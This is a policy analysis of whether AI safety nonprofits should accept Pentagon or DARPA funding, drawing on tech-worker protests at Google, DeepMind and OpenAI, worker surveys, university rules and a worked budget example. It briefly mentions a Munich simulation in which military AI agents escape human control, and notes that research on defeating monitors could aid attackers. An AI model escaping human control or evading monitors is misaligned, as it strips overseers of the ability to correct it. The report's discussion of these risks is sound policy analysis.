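In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to end the company's work on Project Maven because "Google should not be in the business of war". A dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition, as Castelino reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On 1 June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and SiliconANGLE (2018) gave the employees' opposition as the reason. A week later Google published a promise not to build AI for weapons, though it planned to keep working on Maven until the contract ended.

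In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter about Google's military customers, according to TIME. The letter cited reports, many of them about the Israeli military's use of AI and Google's cloud services. The signers asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and arms makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent militaries from using it in future. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer replied that DeepMind wouldn't design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. But the signers were worried about what Google's cloud business did with DeepMind's technology. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of their demands.

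The next protests began in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day OpenAI signed its classified-network deal. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost 1,000.

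Google took two months longer than OpenAI to sign. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, spent that time trying to stop the deal, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never got their verdict. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Google went ahead with its own deal.

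Just before Google signed in April, close to 600 employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The number of signers later grew to about 1,000, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

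A few people resigned publicly. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left over its Pentagon deal. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that Turner left Google in June, as did a director who objected to the Pentagon contracts. Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them.

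Others may have left quietly. Liguori told the BBC that her colleagues feared reprisals and that she was, in principle, barred for life from criticising Google. Google said it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

### Has staff power weakened since 2018?

The smaller number of signatures in 2026 doesn't show that fewer Google employees objected. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' bargaining power. She added that Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal or the April letter.

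The Pentagon had also made it riskier for companies to refuse. In 2018 Google could give up Maven without endangering the rest of its business. By April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted them. A staff protest works when keeping the contract would hurt the company more than giving it up, so even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough in 2026.

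Staff still had some influence. In a March article that Turner quotes, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The brief that Dean and other researchers signed added to these officials' fear that Google might back out again. In February Google had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review.

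After staff and customers objected, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The objectors won changes to the wording, but OpenAI kept the contract.

Turner thought it mattered more who objected than how many did. He guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit but would care a great deal if Dean did. Nobody seems to have tested this. Turner doubts that Dean threatened to leave over the Pentagon contract. Dean left in August to found a company, but there is no public sign that the contract was the reason.

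DeepMind's London staff are now seeking a more permanent say through a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the campaign in May. They want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The 98% covers only people who had already joined the union, and Google noted that its wider staff hadn't voted.

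Talks with management did not produce an agreement. On 12 November two unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that a vote covering 1,200 employees was coming soon.

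Some people who dislike military work stay and try to influence it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that he would prefer OpenAI not to work on weapons or spying. But he saw the Pentagon deal as a chance to make labs measure and guard against AI-enabled mass surveillance, as they already do with bioweapons. One reader replied that researchers who align AI with its owners should quit, because their work makes powerful people more powerful. Others agreed that this was a danger but still thought technical alignment research was worth doing.

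In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argued that a "seat at the table" had achieved nothing at Google, because the contract had no binding limits on the uses he cared about. His account is good evidence about Google, but OpenAI's revised wording suggests that objectors can sometimes achieve a little more, at least when customers are angry too.

### What AI professionals say when asked

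Protest letters show how many people object strongly enough to sign, but not what most AI workers think. Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to find out in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020). They doubted that the Maven protest was typical. Some Microsoft employees had also protested in 2018, against a bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft kept bidding and won.

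In spring 2020, a survey was emailed to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied. When asked how they felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38% of respondents were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

In the survey's experiment, each respondent read about one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Across all five contracts, 64% were willing.

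The gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant, but the percentages are imprecise. Only 19 people read about the headsets for American soldiers, so the 42% figure represents eight people.

If their employer bid for the contract, 36% of respondents across the five versions said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% said they would do nothing and 20% said they would avoid working on it.

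The answers most useful to a safety nonprofit are about what would change people's minds. A majority of respondents said they would be more willing to work on a Pentagon project if the money was only for basic research, and around 40% said the same about a stronger Pentagon commitment to safety. They chose discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work as a drawback more often than low prestige or bad reactions from their peers. An AI Forge project on interpretability would probably appeal to more of them than the headsets did, but some might change their minds if the team tested its method on targeting data.

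The low response rate is a serious weakness because Aiken and colleagues couldn't check whether the people who ignored the email had different opinions, though they found that respondents resembled the wider group in location, type of work and size of employer. Just over half of respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts. People who apply to safety nonprofits may be more worried than most about harmful uses of AI, so the survey could overstate how many of these applicants would accept the work.

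A second survey, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, gave similar results. CSET compared the two and concluded that most tech professionals in both were comfortable working on Pentagon projects, though their comfort varied with the end use. Both surveys took place before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and before the war with Iran, either of which could have changed people's views.

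### Did the public punish OpenAI?

After OpenAI signed, calls to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions spread on social media, according to Future of Life Institute's *DoW vs. Anthropic*. It is much less clear how many people cancelled. The closest figure to a measured effect seems to be in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which reported in March that more than a million new users a day had recently been joining Anthropic.

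That is a lot of people, but it is weak evidence that they were leaving ChatGPT in protest. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the figure to show that Anthropic was becoming a consumer company, and didn't say how many people had joined each day before the dispute. Some of the new users probably came because the dispute was in the news, and others would have come anyway. To measure the boycott's effect, a researcher would need daily sign-ups and cancellations for both products from before and after 27 February. Knowing how many of the people who left ChatGPT had returned by the summer would also help.

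Google's deal attracted less criticism, even though legal experts told Nolan that its terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. This may be because OpenAI signed within hours of a rival being punished and seemed to benefit from it, while Google signed two months later, when such deals had become more common. A DeepMind researcher suspected Google hoped people had moved on and accepted such deals as normal.

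### Officials and foreign partners

A safety group might take defence work partly so that officials will listen to it. Just under half of the people CSET surveyed saw the chance to influence the Pentagon as a benefit of working on its projects. A group that works with the military also learns what officers need, which should make its advice more useful.

The labs' experience is less encouraging. The Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's two limits, despite the company's long record of classified work. Some officials still distrusted Google eight years after it dropped Maven. A nonprofit that takes a Pentagon contract and later pulls out could therefore have less influence than if it had never taken one.

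AI safety nonprofits can reach officials without defence contracts. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and the magazine Foreign Policy ran a simulation in which military AI agents could escape human control. Participants included people from NATO, the United Nations and Congress. It is hard to know whether any of them changed a policy as a result.

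Foreign partners could be a bigger concern. No safety nonprofit appears to have lost a foreign partner over military money, but hardly any are known to have taken it. The risk is probably greatest for a group that brings American and Chinese scientists together, because a Chinese institute would have reason to distrust a partner with Pentagon funding. US-allied European governments have less reason to mind. AI Forge's restrictions on foreign researchers may damage cooperation more than any loss of reputation would.

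### How other researchers and safety groups reacted

According to Castelino, academics boycotted the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 over reports that it was collaborating with a major arms company. But most academics see such a partnership as much worse than a grant to study how models make decisions.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional association, stayed silent when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in February 2026. The association was meeting in Paris at the time, and attendees voted almost unanimously, on a show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to refuse. Its leaders promised to poll all the members, but according to Turner they never held the poll or published a statement. An association that wouldn't comment on the most prominent dispute in its field seems unlikely to campaign against a small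 DARPA grant.

The Center for AI Safety pointed out that no other AI company, including any in China, had faced a penalty equivalent to Anthropic's. It thought the Pentagon had no authority to bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's two limits the "bare minimum" and said it was unclear whether the Pentagon would respect them when it used OpenAI's models.

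In the same newsletters, both groups criticised Anthropic for weakening a separate safety commitment, but neither criticised it for working with the Pentagon in the first place. They might therefore care more about the terms of a DARPA grant than about the grant itself, although two short newsletters are weak evidence of how they would treat a nonprofit.

### What changes at a nonprofit of twenty people

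A nonprofit with twenty staff would lose 5% of its workforce if one person resigned, the same share of DeepMind's staff that signed the 2024 letter. If that person was the only one who understood the method in a DARPA proposal, the project would probably end too. DeepMind's union wants staff to have the right to refuse work. A large company can grant that fairly easily because somebody else can take over, but at a small nonprofit one refusal could stop the project. The nonprofit's employees so have the kind of power that Turner hoped Dean would use at Google. They don't need a petition to use it, and the director can ask all twenty of them for their views in an afternoon.

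DARPA money could also affect who applies for jobs. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team after he left Google, and he had thought he might do better safety work outside the company. A nonprofit without military funding would find it easier to recruit people like him. But a DARPA project might attract engineers who want to work on national security. The people CSET surveyed chose interesting problems more often than any other benefit of Pentagon work.

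A nonprofit with no customers can't suffer a consumer boycott, but it usually has a few donors who each matter far more to it than any one ChatGPT subscriber does to OpenAI. Suppose the nonprofit spends $4 million a year, gets half of it from one philanthropist, and is considering a $300,000 military subcontract. If there is a 15% chance that the philanthropist will leave in protest, the expected loss in the first year is 0.15 × $2 million, or $300,000, which equals the value of the subcontract. If the philanthropist would otherwise have given for several years, even a smaller chance of losing them would cancel out the subcontract, so it makes sense to ask them before applying.

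Some donors would probably approve. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the CNAS paper, is unlikely to object to all such funding on principle. Employees of AI labs also give to safety groups, and some of them may have signed the 2026 letters. But the joint letter opposed only two uses of AI, and the April letter at Google opposed classified work. An unclassified interpretability project would conflict with neither letter, unless the Pentagon later used the results in a way the signers had opposed.

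## On what terms could a safety nonprofit accept?

A director whose staff and donors would tolerate military money still has to decide what terms to insist on. Universities have taken Pentagon money for decades, and some limit which projects they accept. Some safety nonprofits have rules about company money that they could extend to military money, and critics of military funding have suggested other rules. Most of these rules can be grouped into seven conditions.

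| Condition | Worry it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research only | The work leads straight to weapons | The funder still chooses the questions |
| No classified work | Nobody outside can check the research | Unclassified contracts can restrict publication too |
| Everything published | The funder buries awkward results | The military can read the results as well |
| A cap on the military share of income | The nonprofit can't afford to displease the funder | One team may still depend entirely on the money |
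| Public disclosure | Readers can't allow for possible bias | The bias may still be there |
| Staff free to opt out | People have to do work they think is wrong | They still work for an organisation that takes the money |
| A right to leave | The nonprofit is stuck if the terms or the politics change | Leaving may cost more than it can afford |

### Keeping the research open

Carnegie Mellon relies heavily on Pentagon money, but it tries to keep secret work out of its academic departments. Its *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) defines research as restricted if it is classified or if the researchers must wait more than six months to publish. Only "semi-autonomous units", such as the Software Engineering Institute, may do restricted research. Professors can take part only as consultants or on formal leave from their departments. The university expects classified projects to remain a small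 fraction of each unit's research.

A small nonprofit could copy the six-month limit, but it would struggle to copy the separate units, so staff on a classified project would work beside colleagues they couldn't tell about it. Refusing all classified work would be simpler.

That alone wouldn't guarantee the right to publish. DARPA's *Public Release* explains that researchers, including subcontractors, can publish unclassified "fundamental" research without the agency's review, but need its written approval to publish anything else. DARPA also warns grant applicants that if it selects a proposal that doesn't qualify as fundamental, they must change the plan or accept restrictions. A nonprofit should therefore get written confirmation, before it signs, that its own part of the project is fundamental. Even then, according to DARPA's *Fundamental Research*, the agency reserves the right to impose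 restrictions when national security requires them.

A safety group shouldn't promise to publish everything, because a paper on how to defeat a monitor could help an attacker. FAR.AI has a more sensible rule for its consulting work. Under *We are committed to transparency*, it can withhold a result to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing an unfixed flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors. A nonprofit could apply the same rule to Pentagon-funded work, as long as the nonprofit decides what counts as a safety harm.

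"Basic research only" is the weakest of the conditions about openness and purpose, because the Pentagon expects even basic research to be of possible military interest. How much a ban on weapons work excludes depends on what counts as a weapon. Widder and colleagues found that Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists had classed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university hadn't mounted weapons on it. Crusher would probably also have passed the test in the University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research*, which bars programmes whose "sole or primary purpose" is to destroy human life.

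A nonprofit may do better to draw the line at data, by refusing to train or test its methods on targeting data. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the quality of military datasets will probably limit autonomous weapons more than access to general AI methods will, since those methods have already spread around the world. If that is right, the nonprofit would be withholding help that the military can't easily get from published papers. The rule would also be easy to check. But it might keep the nonprofit from winning an AI Forge award, because DARPA wants teams to test their methods on tasks that resemble real missions.

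### Limits on the money, and who checks them

FAR.AI's cap of 10% of revenue applies only to AI developers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has a looser rule that also covers governments. According to CFG's *Our funding*, it accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations, so it seems either could provide a minority of its income. A low cap makes it easier for the organisation to refuse the next contract. It helps less when a team of four gets all its salaries from the current one, and that team will probably write the next proposal.

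Simmons-Edler and his co-authors didn't want universities to give up military money. They saw little threat in defence-funded research that has only a diffuse military benefit or no connection to combat, but they worried about projects that soon lead to deadlier weapons. They wanted clear rules on which military-funded projects are acceptable, along with the ethics training and administrative checks that many universities already require for company-funded research.

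The proposal fits a nonprofit less well than a university. The university official who checks a grant usually doesn't depend on it, but the director of a small nonprofit may both raise the money and approve it, so someone else needs the power to refuse it. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, has its board check donations before the group accepts them. According to Joseph Miller, its director, none of the other board members has ever been paid for their work for PauseAI. A research nonprofit could have its board check military contracts in the same way.

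Disclosure needs some care because the money can pass through several organisations. A university would pay a nonprofit working on an AI Forge project, so the nonprofit's accounts could truthfully list the university without mentioning DARPA. For research on AI in games, Cook proposed that papers also disclose indirect links, such as a civilian grant with a defence partner. Each year, Carnegie Mellon's research council reviews a list of every restricted contract, with its title, sponsor, lead researchers and value, and reports to the faculty and student senates. A nonprofit could quickly publish the same details on its website.

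### Germany's civil clauses

More than 70 German universities, up from 12 in 2009, have adopted a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. AStA Uni Paderborn's *Civil Clause*, an explainer from the student union at one of these universities, traces the idea to just after the Second World War, when the Allies imposed the first clause on a technical university in Berlin that had worked closely with the Nazi war effort.

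A civil clause isn't enough on its own. In November 2013 it emerged that the Pentagon had paid for research at several German universities, including some with civil clauses, according to Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014). IMI (2021), a German group critical of the military, concluded that a civil clause works only alongside a rule that makes funding public. The same applies to a nonprofit, because its staff and donors can't hold it to a ban if they don't know who is funding it.

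German politicians have also turned against the clauses as the country rearms. Bavaria banned them in 2024. A trade union and many individuals challenged the law, but in March 2026 the state's constitutional court declined to consider their case against the ban. The court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) explains that only a university or faculty could claim that the ban violated academic self-government, and none had joined the case. The ban stands, though a university could still challenge it. The court did strike down a rule that could have forced universities to work with the German armed forces, because only the federal parliament can make laws on defence.

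The judges also thought the ban on civil clauses increased scientists' freedom, since such a clause can stop an inventor from letting the military use her work. Paderborn's senate was due to vote in July 2026 on replacing its strict clause with a statement that the university "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society", which would rule out hardly anything. In *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026), the German Rectors' Conference (HRK) advised universities whose clauses conflict with security research to hold an open discussion. It also suggested shared sites where willing researchers could do sensitive work, like Carnegie Mellon's separate units. Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) also recommended keeping most military research outside public universities, but its aim was to protect the universities from secrecy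 and self-censorship.

A nonprofit isn't subject to Bavaria's university law and can keep a civil clause for as long as its board likes. But the German clauses came under pressure just when military money became plentiful, and a nonprofit's board might drop its own clause under the same conditions. Writing the clause into the founding documents would make that harder.

### Letting people leave

At Carnegie Mellon, the head of a restricted project must tell people about the restrictions before they join, and must sign a statement confirming this. The university also can't make a student's admission or financial aid depend on restricted work. The equivalent for a nonprofit would be a promise that nobody's job or promotion depends on joining a military project.

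Staff need to decide early whether to take part, because GovSignals tells AI Forge applicants that a team should be mostly final by the time of the award and that later changes need approval. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must fill in a separate form and upload two identity documents. Some people may be willing to do the research but not to send these documents to the Pentagon, so the right to opt out should cover them too.

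The nonprofit also needs the right to end the contract early. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers and to keep its models available in the meantime, as quoted in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. A research contract could similarly let the nonprofit leave with, for example, 60 days' notice if the Pentagon restricted publication or changed the purpose of the work. The nonprofit would then hand over the code it had finished. Cook expected researchers to need time to give up DARPA grants, because the money pays salaries and some people's visas depend on their jobs. The right to leave is therefore most useful to a nonprofit with enough savings to do without the money.

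### An invented offer

Suppose a nonprofit has 25 staff, an annual budget of $8 million from donors, and six months' spending ($4 million) in reserve. A university invites it to join a DARPA programme and offers it $1.5 million for a year of interpretability research. A real partner would get only part of that sum, because $1.5 million is the first-round cap on an entire AI Forge project.

The contract would provide 16% of the nonprofit's income if it came on top of the $8 million in donations, or 19% if it replaced some of them. Either share would exceed a 10% cap like FAR.AI's. Under such a cap, the nonprofit could accept at most about $890,000 on top of its donations.

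The cost of a sudden cancellation depends on what the nonprofit has done with the money. Suppose it has hired new staff for the project at a total of $125,000 a month.

| When the funder cancels | What the nonprofit does | Cost to the nonprofit | Months of ordinary spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | Lets the new staff go after three months | $375,000 | 0.6 |
| Halfway through | Keeps them until the end of the year | $750,000 | 1.1 |
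| At the very start | Keeps them for the whole year | $1.5 million | 2.3 |

Even the worst case would leave the nonprofit with nearly four months of reserves. If it had started with only $1 million, though, keeping everyone for the year would bankrupt it. It would be safer to give the project to existing staff whose salaries donors already cover. Their other research would have to wait, but a cancellation would cost the nonprofit almost nothing.

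Departures could do more damage. The nonprofit spends $320,000 a year per employee, including computing and rent. If losing an ordinary employee costs it about that much in recruitment, delays and abandoned work, five departures would offset the $1.5 million. That is a fifth of the staff, a much larger share than signed the 2024 letter at DeepMind. But if losing a senior researcher costs $800,000, two senior departures would be enough.

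Those figures assume that DARPA's project is worth as much to the nonprofit as research it would have chosen itself. If it is worth only half as much, the real gain is $750,000, and losing three ordinary staff members or one senior one would cancel it out. Before replying to the university, the director should therefore speak privately to the two or three people whose departure would hurt the nonprofit most.

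### How the answer depends on the organisation

If the hypothetical nonprofit is a technical research group, it could reasonably accept, because other researchers can test its methods and its reserves would keep it running if the funding were cancelled. Its director should still turn the offer down if DARPA won't confirm in writing that the group can publish, or if a key researcher would leave.

The same offer would be a bad deal for an evaluator. A 16% share might satisfy CFG's rule, but knowing that the other 84% of the money came from elsewhere won't reassure a reader who doubts a particular verdict. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove. If it took DARPA's money, it would have to disclose a conflict in every report on OpenAI, Google or xAI, which supply the Pentagon, and on Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court. It could avoid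 the conflict by not assessing those companies, but that would leave it little to assess. An evaluator that badly wanted the research done could help set up a separate organisation for it, with its own board and bank account.

A campaign group should refuse almost any sum. Miller describes public support as PauseAI UK's "whole thing", and the Future of Life Institute turns down donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. If the invented nonprofit were a campaign group funded by the public, a 19% fall in donations would cancel out the $1.5 million. Even if no donor left, opponents could bring up the contract whenever the group criticised a weapon or a Pentagon policy.

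### What no condition can fix

Conditions last only as long as both sides agree to them. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits for some time and then demanded that the company drop them. A nonprofit on a one-year project would risk a similar demand mainly at renewal, when its new staff would be hoping for another year's pay.

The seven conditions also don't help someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in military research at all, or who objects to lending a respected name to the Pentagon. Disclosure even makes the name more useful to officials who want to advertise it.

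Military use of published results is the hardest concern to address, because the condition that protects openness also gives the military free access. DARPA tells AI companies that the programme will advance "the readiness of future national security deployment stacks", meaning the systems that agencies will use on real missions. A nonprofit couldn't release its AI Forge code under a licence that forbids use in weapons, because GovSignals tells teams to use Apache 2.0 or an equally permissive licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. A philanthropist might allow the stricter licence, but the nonprofit couldn't tell whether an army had ignored it on a classified network, and the army's engineers could still read the paper and write their own version.
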